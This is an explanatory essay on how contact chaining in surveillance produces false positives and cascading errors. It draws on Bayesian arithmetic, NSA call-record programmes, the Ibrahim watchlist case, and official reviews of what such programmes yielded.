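The odds form of Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine evidence, and just as easy to combine it wrongly. For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the correct calculation is

odds after both = odds before × (likelihood ratio of A) × (likelihood ratio of B, given A)

If two pieces of evidence, A and B, have a common cause, B adds little information once A is known. An analyst who still uses B's full likelihood ratio counts the shared information twice.

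Suppose three suspected smugglers have all phoned a caterer who is two hops from the original seed. Without the calls as evidence, the odds that the caterer is a smuggler are 1 to 199. Smugglers are ten times as likely as other people in the group to get a call from a suspect. An analyst who treats the calls as independent multiplies the odds by 10 for each call and gets 1,000 to 199, or a probability of 83%.

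But the three suspects are brothers, and all of them rang about the same wedding. Once one brother had hired the caterer, the others were about equally likely to ring whether or not the caterer was a smuggler. The second and third calls therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1. The odds that the caterer is a smuggler are about 10 to 199, a probability of about 5%.

The calculation can also count the seed twice. Suppose the police program's likelihood ratio of 900 is the product of a factor of 30 for suspicious calling habits and a factor of 30 for being within two hops of a known smuggler. The full ratio is suitable for scanning the whole country. But the 1,600 people near a smuggler all share the second factor, so it cannot distinguish between them, and their higher base rate already includes its effect. Only the calling habits count within this group, so a flag raises the odds to 30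 to 199, and precision is 13% instead of 82%.

Critics of data mining made a version of the same error. In January 2003, the policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery warned Congress that a system with 99.9% accuracy, run every month on everyone in the United States, could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year. One run would wrongly flag about 300,000. To reach 3 million, the system would have to flag mostly new people each month, but someone whose habits look suspicious in March will probably look suspicious in April. Jensen and colleagues estimated that assuming otherwise inflated the total by as much as ten times. For the same reason, twelve monthly flags on one person are much weaker evidence than flags from twelve independent tests.

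### Coincidences in large databases

More data can make false alarms more common even when each coincidence is rare. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, modelled a system that checks each person against a list of k suspicious characteristics, such as having visited a certain place. An innocent person matches each characteristic with probability p, and the system flags anyone with at least m matches.

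With 1,000 characteristics and a 0.5% chance of matching each, an innocent person has five matches on average. If the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches, an innocent person has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of being flagged, so in a city of one million innocent people it flags about 226. The chance of matching 15 particular characteristics is far smaller, about 3 in 10³⁵, but the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000, and there are an enormous number of ways to choose them.

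The main result concerns how large a population such a system can screen before it is likely to flag at least one innocent person. Write λ = kp for the average number of chance matches and c = m/λ for how many times higher the threshold is. Up to a constant factor, the critical population is

√λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1

In the example, λ is 5 and c is 3, so the formula gives a critical population of about 1,500 people. The exact calculation gives about 4,400, the population at which one false alarm is expected. Raising the threshold increases the critical population very quickly, but collecting more data under a fixed threshold reduces it. If the list grows from 1,000 to 2,000 characteristics and the threshold stays at 15, the number of false alarms among the million innocent people rises from 226 to about 83,000.

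Flagging nobody by mistake is a strict standard, and an investigator may accept some false alarms to catch several targets. Pollanen also gives a limit for precision, the share of flagged people who are targets. Precision is expected to be at least half only if the search produces, on average, no more false flags than correct ones. In the smuggling case, a search that correctly flags 7.2 smugglers can cover about 7,200 innocent people before precision drops below half. A search of 1,600 people is well within this limit, but a search of 81,000 is far beyond it.

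DNA databases can stay within the limit despite their size. Pollanen puts the chance that two strangers' full DNA profiles match at about one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles should have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match.

If each characteristic on the list is treated as a link to a different suspect, the model can describe a search with many seeds, even though it does not include a graph. A person may then reach the threshold through several chance connections. The numbers would be less reliable, because the basic model assumes that matches are independent and links often are not. Pollanen offers a rough correction. If a person's behaviour changes slowly, with a correlation time of 30 days, a year of daily observations is worth only about six independent ones. Such a person tends to have either very few matches or very many, and people with very many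 make false alarms more common.

Pollanen's prediction that a border security system would last about four years before failing seems too optimistic. The system starts with a list of 100 characteristics and flags anyone who matches at least five. An innocent person has a 1% chance of matching each one, and the list grows by 50% a year. After four years, the average innocent person would have five matches. Even on the first day, an innocent traveller has a 0.37% chance of being flagged, which means about 3,700 false alarms per million people.

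The paper also assumes that different people's matches are independent. Positive dependence between people would generally make at least one false alarm less likely, although the paper states the reverse. If innocent people tend to match together, and each person's chance of a flag is unchanged, the average number of false alarms stays the same, but they occur in clusters and more searches produce none. Pollanen did not test the model on operational surveillance data, which are mostly secret or proprietary, so the size of such clusters is unknown. In a communication graph, a cluster of false alarms could be a group of friends or colleagues who phone one another, and an analyst could easily mistake them for a ring.

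## How does one wrong record, identity or seed produce many wrong leads?

A single mistake can also produce a cluster of false alarms. In a false-positive cascade, each person investigators wrongly flag leads them to more contacts, a few of whom will look suspicious by chance.

### A branching model

The arithmetic is the same as for the spread of an infection. Let m be the number of contacts that investigators examine after each wrong flag, and f the fraction of those contacts whom they wrongly flag in turn. Each wrong flag then leads, on average, to this many more:

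R = mf

If m is 40 contacts and f, the share wrongly flagged, is 0.01, R is 0.4. The first wrong flag leads to 0.4 others on average, those lead to another 0.16, and the total beyond the first approaches R/(1 − R), or about 0.67. If f is 0.03, R is 1.2, and each round produces more wrong flags on average than the one before. The threshold between the two cases is R = 1, which with 40 contacts corresponds to an f of 2.5%. These values are invented, and the model is only an illustration.

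The table gives the average number of extra wrong flags if investigators stop after one, two or three rounds, or never stop.

| Share of contacts wrongly flagged (f) | R | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.64 | 4.37 | keeps growing |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 1,640 | 65,640 | keeps growing |

A hop limit stops the sum after a fixed number of rounds. At 1% the limit hardly matters, because the total barely grows after the third round. At 3% only the limit keeps the total small, since ten rounds would produce 31 extra wrong flags and twenty rounds 224. But the limit works only if people count hops from the original seed. If an analyst can turn a wrongly flagged contact into a new seed, the count restarts from zero.

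The last row shows fully automatic expansion. Software follows every contact without anyone judging it, so f is 1 and the totals match those of an ordinary hop search. A wrong phone number then brings in as many people as a correct one would.

The number of further wrong flags that one wrong flag produces varies widely around the average. With f at 3%, a wrong flag has a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of leading to no others. About 68% of cascades die out even with no limit imposed, and the other third do nearly all the harm. An auditor who follows up three or four wrong flags may well find that all of their cascades died out.

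Hubs can push R above 1 even when the test is strict. In the imaginary country where one phone in 1,000 is a hub, a phone at the end of a link has about 2,030 further contacts on average. The police program that wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people would have an R of about 2 there. Without the hubs, each phone has 31 further contacts and R drops to 0.03. This assumes that investigators flag a hub as readily as any other phone and then examine everyone who called it. They would be unlikely to do that with a voicemail number, but they might with a takeaway restaurant.

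Real investigations will differ from the model in ways that can lower or raise the number of wrong leads. Contacts overlap, so later rounds find fewer new people than the formula predicts. But f may not stay constant. If a link to a suspect itself counts as grounds for suspicion, people near someone wrongly flagged are more likely to be wrongly flagged too.

### Wrong numbers from the phone companies

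Expansion from the first hop to the second was automatic in the programme that replaced NSA's bulk collection of call records. NSA sent each first-hop number back to the phone companies to obtain its contacts.

According to PCLOB's 2020 report on the programme, the companies supplied some wrong first-hop numbers. NSA's systems automatically requested second-hop records for those numbers too. The systems thus treated a person who had never spoken to the target as a contact, and added that person's own contacts as the second hop.

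NSA checked the incoming records, but only to see whether each field held a plausible value. This check can catch a phone number with a missing digit or a call that ended before it began, but not a valid phone number that belongs to the wrong person.

FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019) quotes a comment that one bad first-hop record "can generate a huge number of bad call records on the second hop". The number of people wrongly added depends on whose phone number is in the bad record. An ordinary phone might add 40 people, and a marketing line thousands. The two-hop limit stopped the chain there, so those people's own contacts were not added.

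The second-hop records could accurately describe real calls, but NSA's reason for having them was wrong, and nothing inside a record shows that. To find the affected records, an auditor would have to trace each one back to the first-hop record that prompted the request, then determine whether that first-hop record was true, even though the first-hop errors had already passed for valid data once.

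PCLOB reported that the affected records made up a fraction of one percent of the total. Even a tenth of one percent would be 434,000 of the records that NSA received in 2018 alone. NSA could not isolate the affected records, so it deleted all the records, including the accurate ones.

By then, some of the errors had spread beyond the call-record database. Inaccurate records had supported four applications to the surveillance court, and NSA recalled one intelligence report. Those numbers are small compared with the millions of records, and the applications may have contained other evidence too. Still, deleting the records did not correct the documents that relied on them, so someone also had to find those documents.

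### Starting points that nobody had approved

A mistaken seed comes one step earlier than a mistaken first-hop number, and every result of the search depends on it. NSA's main safeguard in the earlier bulk programme was to require reasonable, articulable suspicion for every seed. In January 2009, the court learned that one routine use of the records had bypassed this requirement from the start.

NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with newly arrived call records and alerted the counterterrorism staff to any match. The problem with the list came up on 9 January, when Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at NSA, according to a memorandum from the U.S. government (2009). The government notified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court six days later. In an order of 2 March, the court (2009)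 said that the list had held 17,835 numbers on 15 January, of which only 1,935 (11%) had met the standard.

At one time, contact with a seed was enough to put some numbers on the list. In August 2006, NSA told the court that the list included American numbers that had been in direct contact with a foreign seed. NSA said that it did not use these numbers as seeds, and that listing them was a quicker way to get the results it would have obtained by querying the foreign number each day. It later reported that it had stopped listing them that same month.

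The 15,900 unapproved numbers are not a count of wrong seeds. The Los Angeles Times' *NSA admits wrongly adding 16,000 phone numbers to ‘alert list’* (2013) accurately reported that they "had not been shown to be reasonably linked to a terrorist", but many may have belonged to people whom NSA had good reason to watch under its other powers. The government also said the process allowed further analysis of the call records only for approved numbers, so a match on an unapproved one should not have started a chain. The figure is strong evidence that NSA had poor control over which numbers it compared with Americans' call records, but much weaker evidence of how many people came under false suspicion.

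Another incident in the same order is closer to a search from wrong seeds. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts queried the call records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had tested against the standard. If each number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, the first hop alone would contain about 95,000 phones, though the order does not give the actual results.

NSA suspended the analysts' access until they had more training, and changed the software so that users had to switch on access to the call records deliberately. One analyst did not install the new version and queried five more unapproved numbers. Two other analysts queried 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new software in place.

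The alert list went uncorrected for so long partly because of an error in NSA's first report to the court, in August 2006. In it, NSA counted 3,980 numbers on the list and stated that all the foreign ones had met the standard. An NSA lawyer had drafted the report and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true. None of them corrected the error, and similar wording went into every later report until December 2008. NSA explained that the people who reviewed the draft had understood its terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

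The judge did not accept all of NSA's explanations. Some staff had apparently believed that the court's restrictions covered only "archived" data and not records that had just arrived. The court said this reading "strains credulity" because it would let NSA decide when the restrictions applied by choosing when to archive a record.

### When two people become one

The right number can still lead to the wrong person. Entity resolution works by comparing records in pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of records. A million records form about 500 billion pairs:

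1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹¹

Suppose the software wrongly matches only one pair of records in a billion. With one million records, it would still make about 500 false merges, each of which turns two people into one. Two million records would produce about 2,000 false merges, and 50 million about 1.25 million. This is the base-rate problem again, since almost every possible pair consists of two different people.

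Practical systems usually compare only records that already have something in common, such as a surname or a postcode, rather than every pair. This removes most of the work and many chances for error, but the remaining pairs are the most alike, so the software will get a larger share of them wrong. People with common names, or from communities that share a few surnames, are more likely to be confused with somebody else.

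A false merge gives one node two people's contacts. In the smuggling example, suppose the cousin has the same name and year of birth as an accountant in another city, and the software merges them. If the accountant has 40 contacts, a two-hop search from the smuggler will now collect all 40, although none of them is connected to him.

The number of wrong leads depends on how far from the seed the merge occurs. If the software confuses the accountant with the smuggler, the accountant's 40 contacts are one hop from the seed, and about 1,600 of their contacts are two hops away. If it confuses the accountant with the supplier, who is two hops from the seed, a two-hop search stops there, so the accountant may come under suspicion but his contacts do not.

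False merges also make strangers appear to share an acquaintance. Each of the accountant's 40 contacts now appears to know somebody who knows the smuggler. If two people have 40 contacts each, merging them falsely links 1,600 pairs of strangers in this way, and 500 such merges link 800,000 pairs. An analyst looking for a go-between in two suspects' chains may find the merged node. Because it has only 80 contacts, it looks more convincing than a voicemail number, and a filter that removes hubs would leave it in.

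One false match can join more than two records. If record 1 matches record 2, and record 2 matches record 3, software may put all three under one identity without comparing records 1 and 3. If two people already have ten records each, a false match between one record from each person can put all twenty under one identity.

Stricter matching reduces false merges but causes more false splits, in which one person remains as two nodes. If the supplier uses a second phone and the software fails to connect it with the first, the search will miss everyone he contacts only on the second.

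A graph that ignores dates also merges two users when a phone number or internet address passes from one to the other. In a similar error, British police arrested an innocent person because a data request gave the wrong year.

### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

A mistake attached to a person's name can spread without any phone records. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawsuit against the US government documents such a case in unusual detail. The mistake spread through copies of an entry about one person, which the branching model leaves out.

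In November 2004, FBI agent Kevin Kelley filled in a form to nominate Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect studying for a doctorate at Stanford University, to several watchlists. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2019) reproduces the form, which asked the agent to tick the lists on which the person should *not* appear. Kelley instead ticked the four lists he wanted her on. He left the boxes for the no-fly list and a border inspection database empty, so Ibrahim was added to both.

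Kelley put Ibrahim on the wrong lists. He had meant to put her on others, including the "selectee" list for extra screening at airports. How she first came to be considered for a watchlist is unknown, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. One possible explanation is a confusion of names. Ibrahim belonged to Jemaah Islah Malaysia, a professional association, and Kelley asked her in an interview about Jemaah Islamiyah, a terrorist organisation. But the trial judge declined to find that Kelley had mixed them up. The government eventually conceded that she had never been a threat.

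The entry spread because the lists were linked. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014) describes a central Terrorist Screening Database that exports names to other agencies' lists, including the no-fly list, visa and border databases, and lists for Canada and Australia. When Ibrahim arrived at San Francisco airport on 2 January 2005, needing a wheelchair after surgery, airline staff found her name and called the police. Officers handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. An official then told her she was off the no-fly list, and she flew the next day.

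The State Department was meanwhile preparing to cancel Ibrahim's student visa. On 3 January, an official there said a stack of pending cancellations, including hers, contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official saw no practical way to learn why the FBI was investigating each person except to call every agent, and had no time for that. The office would therefore treat the opening of an investigation as "a prima facie indicator of potential ineligibility". It cancelled her visa on 31 January. In February, a colleague said the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that she would probably qualify for a new visa.

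This is a small example of a cascade. The visa office treated the existence of the FBI's investigation as a finding, although the FBI had opened it to gather information. The office then added a note to its own database warning that Ibrahim might be inadmissible. An official who read the note years later would see that her visa had been cancelled, which was true, and might take the cancellation as a second reason for suspicion.

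But the visa office might have cancelled Ibrahim's visa even if Kelley had completed the form correctly. The stack was based on entries from the FBI office whose form he had used, and he had intended to put her on the visa list anyway.

Her later history is even harder to trace. A copy of the order without most of its redactions, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2014), records these changes:

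| Date | Ibrahim's status |
|---|---|
| January 2005 | Off the no-fly list, but still in the central database and on the selectee and visa lists |
| December 2005 | Off the selectee list; around this time, onto the lists for Canada and Australia |
| September 2006 | Out of the central database |
| March 2007 | Back in the central database |
| May 2007 | Out again |
| October 2009 | Back in, under a secret exception to the usual standard |

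The trial revealed neither the reasons for the additions in 2005 and March 2007 nor whether the other agencies had deleted their copies when the central database did. The government treated the reasons for the 2009 entry as a state secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether that entry was related to the first mistake. The judge left the question open, finding only that Ibrahim "reasonably suspects" a connection. In December 2009, a consular officer refused her another visa and wrote "(Terrorist)" on the form.

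Her daughter, Raihan Mustafa Kamal, an American citizen, also had trouble when she tried to fly to the trial in 2013. Border officials matched her to a record in the central database. The record was in a category for people who might be inadmissible to the United States, which does not apply to citizens. Within six minutes the officials saw that she was probably a citizen. They still asked for extra checks, because the airline's data did not list her citizenship, and sent the airline an email headed "POSSIBLE NO BOARD REQUEST". Kamal missed her flight. Officials corrected her record the next day, and the judge called the episode a government error. The findings do not explain why the database had a record on her.

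### Why corrections reach fewer places than errors

The judge compared an entry in the central database to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Entries can persist partly because an agency that receives an exported entry gets its own copy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that removing the original would not automatically have removed data already exported. An error from 2004 could therefore remain in the visa database after officials had corrected it at the source.

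Correcting every copy would not correct the conclusions people had drawn from them. The visa office's note was a new record with its own date and author and no reference to the FBI form it depended on, so a program that searched for copies of the form's contents would not find it. NSA's second-hop records posed a similar difficulty, since each was accurate and only its history showed that NSA should not have had it.

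It was also easier to add a name than to remove one. The nomination form stated that the person would go onto all the appropriate lists if the agent ticked nothing. Removing a name required somebody to reopen the case. In February 2006, an official asked for Ibrahim's removal from every watchlist because the case was closed and she had no link to terrorism, but her name stayed in the central database for another seven months.

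The people best placed to notice an error often did not know about it. The government did not tell people they were on a watchlist. Ibrahim asked for a review in March 2005. Almost a year later, she received a letter stating that officials had corrected her records if a correction was warranted, but not whether they had found a mistake. Under the procedure described in the judge's findings, the unit that reviewed such complaints relied on existing records and did no new fieldwork, though it could contact the nominating agency. Such a review may confirm records that are wrong. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath.

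A wrong entry can do harm as long as it remains in any one database, so officials have to correct every copy. Even diligent officials can easily miss one. Suppose ten databases hold the entry and officials have a 90% chance of correcting each, independently of the others. The chance that they correct all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the agencies later exchange data again, a single uncorrected copy could restore the error in the other databases.

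The judge therefore ordered the government to search ten named databases and lists, delete the 2004 designations or mark them as erroneous, and swear that it had done so. The order also barred agencies from relying on what Kelley had meant to put on the form. If the FBI still wanted Ibrahim on a list, it had to submit a new nomination on a correctly completed form.

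## What did contact chaining by intelligence agencies yield?

Investigators may accept some wrong leads if a search also finds people they would otherwise have missed. Public evidence is available on the results of three American programmes. President George W. Bush authorised the first, code-named Stellar Wind, in October 2001. The second, the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, took over part of Stellar Wind in 2006. The third, a two-hop programme, replaced bulk collection at the end of 2015. Reviewers counted leads in the first programme, cases in the second and intelligence reports in the third, so the figures are not directly comparable.

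### Stellar Wind

Under Stellar Wind, the NSA collected the content of international calls and emails, and records of who had contacted whom, without court orders. It passed tips to the FBI, which sent them to its field offices as leads. The fullest account comes from the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), the agencies' internal watchdogs, who reviewed the programme for Congress. The public at first got only a short unclassified summary. Six years later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2015) announced the release of a partly declassified version of the full report.

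In early 2006, the FBI ran two statistical studies to find out what share of the tips had made a "significant" contribution to identifying terrorists or terrorist activity in the United States. A tip counted if, as a result, agents identified a terrorist, the government deported a suspected terrorist, or the FBI gained an informant who could report on terrorists.

The first study took a sample of leads from about October 2001 to December 2005 and judged 1.2% of them significant. The second covered all the leads from August 2004 to January 2006 and, as emptywheel noted, found no significant results. The two periods overlap by 17 months. If both studies judged leads in the same way, every significant lead in the first sample must date from before August 2004. The leads may have become less useful, but the later ones also had less time to produce results before the FBI counted.

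The 1.2% is not the share of leads that pointed to real terrorists. The deported people were only suspects, and an informant can report on terrorists without being one, but a tip that added detail about a terrorist the FBI already knew might not count as significant. The figure also covers more than contact chaining. The separate volume by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2009) describes one NSA process for intercepted content and another for phone and email records, and the FBI's percentage includes leads from both.

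FBI leaders, including the director, Robert Mueller, concluded partly from the first study that the programme was "of value". Mueller told the inspectors general that the FBI had to follow every lead to prevent attacks, and that he would not "dismiss the potency of a program" because of its hit rate. This is reasonable if one good lead might stop a massacre, since that would justify 82 fruitless enquiries. But those enquiries take agents away from other work. Managers in the field offices complained that the FBI's system for handling the tips did not rank threats properly and left them little freedom to do so themselves.

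Michael Hayden, who had run NSA when the programme began, argued that if it had existed before the September 11 attacks, it would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers. There was less evidence of what it achieved after the attacks. The CIA had no system for tracking whether the programme's tips contributed to successful operations, and analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center could not recall specific examples of tips they could act on. Officials at the various agencies tended to cite the same few cases as successes. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme's information had value in some investigations but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

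### Bulk phone records under Section 215

*Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020), a law journal article on the bulk phone records programme and its successor, traces how official claims for the records shrank quickly once outsiders could question them. In 2013 Keith Alexander, then NSA's director, told a House committee that the records had provided critical leads to help prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. He later cited 54 cases, but that count was for NSA's bulk programmes as a group. By December of that year he was speaking of eight events in which the Section 215 phone records had played a role.

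The most thorough outside check was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, three of the five members endorsed the report's conclusions. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board examined a handful of investigations in detail, according to a summary by Free Government Information, a site run by librarians.

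The records did help identify one previously unknown suspect in the United States, Basaaly Moalin. He had given material support to al-Shabaab, a Somali militia with ties to al-Qaeda. His case is consistent with the board's finding because the support went to a group fighting in Somalia, not to a plot against Americans.

The two dissenters were Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook. They agreed with the majority that the programme was constitutional under existing Supreme Court rulings, but not that it should end. Brand argued that a preventive programme should be judged over the longer term, and not only by whether it has already been the key to stopping an unknown attack. This is a fair objection to the board's standard, because few investigations depend on one source, and phone records can save detectives time without changing how a case ends. It is a weaker answer to the small number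 of cases, because the government was defending the programme and had every reason to present its best ones.

### The two-hop programme of 2015 to 2019

According to PCLOB's 2020 report, the third programme cost more than $100 million over its three years of operation, and NSA issued 15 intelligence reports that drew on its records. That is nearly $7 million per report. NSA itself considered that number of reports extremely low. The government told PCLOB that a programme of similar cost and length would normally produce thousands or tens of thousands.

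Of the 15 reports, one followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The other 12 concerned people with suspected terrorist ties, such as a possible recruiter for Islamic State. PCLOB's staff read 14 of the reports and found them much alike. They contained charts of a target's contacts, sometimes with information about particular contacts.

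NSA and the FBI knew of no feedback given at the time on whether any report had been useful, so the FBI later compared the reports with information it already had.

| Reports | What the FBI found |
|---|---|
| 11 | Repeated information already in FBI files |
| 2 | Repeated information the FBI had obtained through other legal process |
| 1 | Contained new information; the FBI opened a foreign intelligence investigation |
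| 1 | Contained new information; the FBI vetted one person and took no further action |

The investigation concerned a phone number that US authorities already knew, according to a passage of the board's report in Elliot Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program* (2020). The public version of the report does not include the investigation's outcome.

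The report that prompted this investigation combined information from the two-hop programme with information NSA had obtained under another legal power. PCLOB described the programme's contribution as relevant "first hop" information, meaning the target's direct contacts. The second hop accounted for most of the growth in the number of people whose records NSA received. However, the public record contains no example of an investigation that began because of a contact two hops away, though the redacted passages may include one.

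The count of fifteen reports may also understate what two-hop contact chaining could produce with accurate records. NSA knew that some of the phone companies' records were wrong, which made it reluctant to rely on them alone. It also told PCLOB that phone records were unlikely to show a suspect's whole social network, because people communicate in other ways. So the low count is strong evidence against this programme, but weaker evidence against contact chaining as a method.

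### The case for chaining

Bamzai and Nitze, the two board members who argued for looking past the first hop, drew the same distinction in their statement in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report. They wrote that the value of multi-hop analysis in the abstract "may be substantial", but that the value of this programme was not.

Bamzai and Nitze's general argument was that a second hop can reveal the shape of a group and save time. If investigators are watching A, who talks to C, they have no reason to look at B until C's records show that B talks to C as well. The same records might reveal that C is the hub of a network whose other members never contact one another. One order covering two hops also means fewer applications to the surveillance court, each of which can take "days or weeks". Bamzai and Nitze wondered whether the work involved sometimes deters investigators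 from seeking orders they could lawfully get.

However, this saving also allows more errors. An investigator who has to apply separately for C's records must justify the request, and may then notice that C is a takeaway or that the number is wrong. Under the two-hop programme, software requested C's records automatically. Bamzai and Nitze acknowledged the burden of extra data, citing restaurants, banks and telemarketers. The slower method also seems to have worked well enough. PCLOB pointed out that the FBI can obtain one hop with a grand-jury subpoena, among other powers, and then extend its map of a suspect's network through a series of individual court orders. That helps explain why the FBI already knew what was in so many of the reports.

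Landau and Lubin argued that phone records had once been more valuable than they were by 2015. The usual example is a call that two of the September 11 hijackers, al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar, made from San Diego to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen. NSA was listening to the safe house's line but did not learn where the call came from until it was too late. Hayden later said that a database of American phone records would have produced the San Diego number at once.

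That search would have needed only one hop from a seed that was certainly connected to al-Qaeda, so it is a good argument for keeping phone records but not for following them over many hops. It is also uncertain whether anyone would have run the search. American officials expected the coming attacks abroad, and Landau and Lubin noted that finding the other end of the call was not a high priority.

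Terrorist organisations and phone use then changed. Al-Qaeda had a centralised, somewhat corporate structure, while Islamic State recruited more loosely. People also moved from phone calls to internet messaging, which does not appear in phone companies' records of calls and texts. Landau and Lubin concluded that these changes had removed most of the value of the call records even before Congress approved the new programme, and that Congress had failed to check whether the records were still useful.

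A British review of a different system was more favourable. In August 2016, David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported to Parliament that bulk collection of communications data was useful. He added that this should not cast doubt on PCLOB's findings about the American programme. The British powers covered all kinds of communications data, not just calls and texts, and the two countries faced different threats.

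The British agencies also used their data far more. MI5 made 20,042 applications in 2015, whereas NSA had fewer than 300 approved seeds in 2012. The comparison is rough because an application is not the same as a seed. Britain kept the records for 12 months, compared with five years at NSA.

Anderson's team worked largely from case studies and internal documents that the agencies provided. Such evidence can show that bulk data helps sometimes, or even often, but it can't establish a success rate, because nobody counted the searches that led nowhere or the innocent people they brought under suspicion.

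### Is ruling people out a result?

Defenders of these programmes often point out that a search can be useful even when it finds nothing. After an attack, investigators checking whether the attacker had help can turn to other work if they find no suspicious contacts in the phone records. Landau and Lubin listed this "negative reporting" among the real benefits of the bulk phone records, along with help in deciding which urgent leads to pursue first.

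How much an empty search is worth depends on how often it would have found an accomplice who existed. Let p be the chance of an accomplice before the search, and s the chance that the search would reveal one. If the search always comes up empty when there is no accomplice, then

chance of an accomplice after an empty search = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose investigators start with a 10% chance that the attacker had an accomplice. If a search of the records would find 90% of accomplices, finding none lowers the chance to about 1%. But if the search would find only 20%, because most accomplices use messaging apps, finding none lowers the chance only to about 8%. The investigators have then learnt almost nothing, and they may be worse off if the empty search reassures them.

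As people moved to internet messaging, searches of phone records led to fewer discoveries, and a search that found nothing became less informative. The argument for reporting such empty results was much stronger in 2001 than in 2016, when NSA searched the records after the Columbus and Orlando attacks.

Clearing an individual is different from showing that an attacker acted alone. In the earlier example, eight of the 1,600 people near a known smuggler were smugglers, and the test caught 90% of smugglers. If the test does not flag someone, the chance that they are a smuggler falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. The police would probably not have investigated that person anyway, so the result saves them no work.

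Clearing someone is a real benefit if investigators already suspected them for another reason, but it only undoes harm if the search itself created the suspicion. The person the FBI vetted after the fifteenth report could belong to either group, since the public record does not show whether the FBI had an earlier reason for interest.

Hayden applied the same reasoning to the whole country. He told the inspectors general that Stellar Wind had helped establish that terrorist cells were not embedded in the United States to the extent people had feared. That would be valuable to know, but judging the programme's contribution requires knowing what share of real cells it would have detected, and the inspectors general reported no such figure. Without one, officials can count the programme as a success whether or not it finds terrorists.

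### Why low yield is not a false-positive rate

A false-positive rate depends on how many innocent people a search examined, and there is no count of those whose records NSA examined under Stellar Wind. The government blacked out even the number of leads in the declassified report. Reading the 1.2% as a false-positive rate of 98.8% would therefore repeat the mistake Jonas and Harper made about Asher's list of suspects.

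Yield also differs from precision. The 11 reports that repeated FBI files produced no new information, but they may have been entirely correct. A lead can also name a real terrorist and produce no result because the person has left the country. The inspectors general came closest to describing precision when they said that most of the Stellar Wind leads turned out to have no connection to terrorism. This puts precision below half, but it could have been 40% or 2%.

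Low yield is still a concern because many leads bring a person to the FBI's attention. An agency that expects one lead in 83 to matter should treat a new lead as a reason to check, not as a finding about the person named. Otherwise, it may use the people named in the other 82 as starting points for further searches.

*FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives more recent figures, but they cover the FBI's "assessments" rather than contact chaining. Assessments are the preliminary enquiries the FBI makes before deciding whether to investigate. It opened and closed about 127,000 of them from 2018 to 2024. About 14% of Type I/II assessments became investigations. The total also includes Type III assessments, so the 14% rate can't be applied to all 127,000.

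An assessment needs an authorised purpose and a clear objective, but no particular facts that point to wrongdoing. An investigation needs allegations, reports or facts that suggest a possible crime or threat. The 14% is therefore the share of enquiries that met this higher standard of suspicion, not the share that found a criminal. It unsurprisingly exceeds Stellar Wind's 1.2%, because opening an investigation is much easier than identifying a terrorist or recruiting an informant.

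The assessments also cover federal crimes of every kind, and the published totals do not identify the ones that began with a chain of contacts. To measure what chaining yielded, the FBI would have to record the origin of each assessment, the number of hops between the person and the seed, and the outcome of the case. Mueller made a similar point about Stellar Wind when he told the inspectors general that it is very difficult to judge an intelligence programme without "tagging" its leads.

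### Powers that remain in late 2026

Congress prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 in 2015. The NSA had already shut down the two-hop programme when the law behind it expired on 15 March 2020. A saving clause preserved the old powers only for investigations that began, or offences that took place, before that date.

American agencies can still follow contacts by other means. The FBI can use subpoenas and individual court orders to move outward one step at a time. NSA collects communications records abroad under Executive Order 12333 (1981), and it combined these records with the two-hop data in the reports that PCLOB reviewed. Another source has been Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government targets foreigners outside the United States. Congress has granted that power only for a few years at a time. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act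 2016 allows the intelligence agencies to obtain communications data in bulk with a warrant. Analysts may then search the data for contacts without returning to the phone companies for each hop.

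## What happens when suspicion follows money from account to account?

Fraud investigators follow payments much as intelligence agencies follow calls, but they act sooner. The NSA wrote reports about the people it found, whereas a bank that finds stolen money in an account can lock the account before anyone has asked the owner where the money came from.

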